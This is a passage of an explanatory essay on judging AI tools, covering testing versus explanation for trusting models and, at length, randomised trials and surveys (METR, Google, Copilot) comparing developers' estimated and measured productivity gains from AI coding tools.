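The optimistic interviewees can reasonably argue that careful testing can justify trust in a model that nobody understands. If a hospital tests a model on 1,000 of its own patients, chosen at random, and the model is correct for 900 of them, its accuracy on similar patients is probably between 88% and 92%. This conclusion requires no knowledge of how the model works. D'Amour and colleagues likewise describe an ordinary test as a guarantee about future data of the same kind. A silent trial, such as the one Mass General Brigham ran with its sepsis model, gives a hospital this sort of evidence before any patient depends on the result.

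The guarantee ends when the data change. In the furnace example, no test with two working sensors can show which model will still work when a sensor fails. The engineers have to think of disconnecting one, and finding the right tests is harder in a hospital, where far more things can fail. Rare failures are also hard to rule out, because a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one case in 1,000.

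Models that fit the early data from an epidemic equally well can predict very different peaks. A standard epidemic model has one parameter for how quickly infected people pass on the disease and another for how long they remain infectious. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the first weeks of data reveal only the growth rate, which many pairs of values can produce. Suppose infections grow by 10% a day. If people are infectious for ten days, about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, but if they are infectious for two days, the peak will be about 1.5%. Epidemiologists choose between such pairs using outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

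Knowing what a model relies on can also help engineers choose which conditions to test. An engineer who sees that a model puts all its weight on sensor B has a reason to test it without that sensor. This is a more modest use of explanation tools than judging whether a model is trustworthy, and it does not require a complete explanation.

The tools have exposed real faults when people treated their output as a reason to investigate. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one participant asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another, with only two months' experience of machine learning, worried that the model had learned something about one narrow group that would not last as its members grew older. In the chest X-ray research, saliency maps highlighted the side markers, and the researchers then confirmed the markers' influence by experiment. A spike at age 38 is likewise only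 a reason for suspicion, which a data scientist could follow up in a few minutes by counting the 38-year-olds in the dataset and comparing their incomes with those of people aged 37 and 39.

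## Software developers' estimates of how much AI helps them

Software developers have no quick way to check whether an AI tool saves them time. They do each task only once, with the tool or without it, and have to guess how long it would have taken the other way.

In research on AI coding tools, developers' own reports are the most common evidence of their productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Wittig's literature review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), found that the benefits look stronger in studies of people's perceptions than in studies that use objective measures. METR, the group that had project maintainers review models' patches, has compared developers' estimates with measured times for the same people.

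### A trial on developers' own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on the task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive with AI by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

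The trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Developers were allowed to use AI on 136 of the tasks but not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 60 minutes without AI.

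| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% (interval 2% to 39%) | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

The developers thought AI had saved them 12 minutes an hour, but it had added 11. The outside experts were further off, although the researchers had described the trial to them in detail and offered to pay them for accuracy. The developers were much better at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without it.

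The overestimate is better established than the slowdown. The study had only 16 developers, and the interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. But even at 2%, a task that takes 60 minutes without AI would have taken 61 minutes with it, 13 more than the developers believed.

The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they had spent on each task. This is easier than guessing how long a task would have taken under other conditions, and the researchers could check many of the reports against screen recordings. The average time was 34% higher with AI before any adjustment. The tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%. Other methods of analysis also showed a slowdown.

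### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues analysed 84 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more than the time saved on writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

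The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI;
- they already knew their projects very well;
- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI's output was often unreliable;
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

The evidence was unclear for ten other possible causes and counted against the remaining six. One of those six was the developers' unfamiliarity with the Cursor editor, but developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. The trial was too small to test the causes separately, and Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative.

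Optimism about AI can cause a slowdown because the developers did not have to use it. Someone who knew which tasks AI would slow down could have done those without it and lost little time. In the recordings the researchers checked, however, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed.

Some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Several developers said that using AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Easier work may also feel faster, which would help explain why they thought they had saved time, but the trial did not test this. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study "does not fully speak to" the reasons for the gap, as Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?*

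### Earlier trials that found a benefit

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a mid-2024 trial of Google's own AI tools. The researchers gave 96 Google engineers the same task, adding a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code, and randomly assigned half of them to use three AI features. Those engineers took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 minutes for the others.

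After adjusting for factors such as seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%. The 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result is not statistically significant, though the unadjusted comparison is (p = 0.038). The researchers acknowledge that evaluating their own company's tools carries a risk of bias.

The intervals from Google and METR barely overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the results differ. Familiarity with the code may explain much of the difference. Google's engineers had to find their way around new files, and an AI tool can speed that up. METR's developers had less to learn from such a tool. Within METR's trial, the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying their result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

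Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, freelancers worked on a small, self-contained task. Those with Copilot were 56% faster (95% interval 21% to 89%) but estimated their gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people tend to underestimate themselves on easy tasks.

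The Copilot result became well known, usually as 55%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, calls this the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. It traces the figure to a trial in which GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server. Building a server from scratch in about two hours is a poor guide to work on a ten-year-old project with a million lines of code, so the trial does not support applying the figure to software development in general.

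### The follow-up trial and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. Its February 2026 report, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), uses data from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The two estimates now pointed towards a benefit from AI, but both confidence intervals included zero.

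| Trial | Change in time with AI (interval) | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | −21% (−40% to +3%) | 47 minutes (36 to 62) |
| METR, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 49 minutes (37 to 65) |
| METR follow-up, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 58 minutes (51 to 65) |

METR calls the new data unreliable and thinks the data probably understate the benefit, mainly because of the tasks and developers missing from the trial. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 60 minutes without AI. With AI, six would take 54 minutes each and the other four 15 minutes each.

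1. The researchers ask her to list her tasks before a coin flip decides which of them she may do with AI.
2. She knows that each task she lists has a 50% chance of ending up in the group without AI. She does not want to spend an hour on work that AI could finish in 15 minutes, so she leaves those four tasks off the list.
3. The coin flip divides the other six fairly. They take 54 minutes each with AI and 60 without, so the trial shows a saving of 10%.
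4. Across all ten tasks, AI would have cut the total from 600 minutes to 6 × 54 + 4 × 15 = 384, a saving of 36%.

The trial correctly estimates how much AI helps her with the tasks on the list, but its estimate is far too low for her work as a whole. Collecting more tasks in the same way would not help, because she would leave out the same kind of task again. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

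More developers than before also refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost many of the people who expected AI to help them most. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse, but it believes that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of them. This undermines the randomisation. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less useful than it is. Task times were harder to measure than in the first trial because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

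METR's conclusion depends partly on the developers being right about which tasks AI would speed up, although the first trial showed how wrong their expectations could be. If they had held back tasks on which AI made no unusual difference, leaving them out would not have biased the result. An outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives their judgement some support. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster, but the highest of many estimates tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

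Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. METR did so in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot compares the two models on a single task but doesn't measure how much either one helped.

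### What 349 technical workers reported

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because it changes what they choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would take 120 hours without it. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the week's output would take 156 hours without AI, so she could truthfully say that she works 3.9 times as fast. But without AI she would never have spent three weeks on the website, and it may be worth little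 to her employer.

METR doubts that even the figures for value are accurate. It examined the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two more, thought one had probably increased the amount of work done rather than its value, and had too little information about the other two.

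The respondents' answers were broadly consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, in the middle of the period in which METR's first trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the respondents mostly did different kinds of work from the developers in the trial. However, those developers had also reported similar gains, despite the measured slowdown.

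The sample may also favour enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to complete a long survey. METR notes that surveys generally show larger gains than experiments, but most of the surveys are more recent, so some of the difference could reflect better tools.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Knowing about the first trial may have led them to make more realistic estimates or to lower their estimates too much, or AI may help less with their work. METR weakly favours the first explanation. If that explanation is right, learning that people tend to overestimate their gains can make someone's own estimate more realistic.

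### From faster coding to finished software

A developer can also be right about her own coding speed and wrong about what it does for the rest of her work. In July 2026, METR published a formula for converting a gain in coding speed into an overall gain:

overall gain = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time a person spent coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes with AI, and σ describes how easily more coding can make up for less of the other work. Suppose someone spends half of an eight-hour day coding and AI makes the coding three times as fast. If every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work (σ = 0), the same output now takes 4/3 + 4 = 5.3 hours. The overall gain is then a factor of 1.5, and even instant coding could not raise it above 2. If more code can readily replace other work (σ = 2), tripling the coding speed gives an overall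 gain of 2.

The time colleagues spend reviewing code can also limit the gain. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity without a matching rise in output. At firms using AI agents, reviews of new code took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. A developer who finishes her part sooner may notice the time she saved but not the extra time a colleague spends checking her code.

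MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study with a similar result, in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

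### Forecasts of progress that were too low

Experts have also made the opposite error of expecting too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One of its earlier papers found that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including MMLU.

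The top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of difficult programming problems by 2030, well above the median. Other forecasters have been more accurate. In a survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

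Forecasting a benchmark score differs from judging how useful a tool is, because a model's score on a flawed benchmark can rise without the model becoming more useful. Someone can therefore underestimate future benchmark scores and overestimate how much a tool helps her without contradicting herself.

In informal polls discussed in METR's late-2026 study of Anthropic, employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). These figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how much the employees exaggerated. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people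 answered with little thought and individual gains do not speed up a whole company by the same amount, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Some people outside Anthropic had underestimated the speedup. METR's own team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's overall estimate was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so the low end of its range matches the high end of Greenblatt's. The estimate is also difficult for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in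 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Overestimating how much AI helps now can lead a developer to underestimate how fast it is improving. Suppose a developer believed in early 2025 that AI was cutting the time her work took by 20%, when it was actually adding 19%. A year later it cuts the time by 30%, and she estimates this correctly. She sees an improvement of 10 percentage points, but the real improvement is 49. If she expects another 10 points the next year, her forecast will probably be too low.

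Nobody has yet tested whether this happens. METR would like to survey the same workers again, which would let it compare the gains they report in March 2027 with the 2.5-fold gain in value that the median respondent forecast for that date. Both figures would be the workers' own estimates, so METR would still need to measure their work to check either one.
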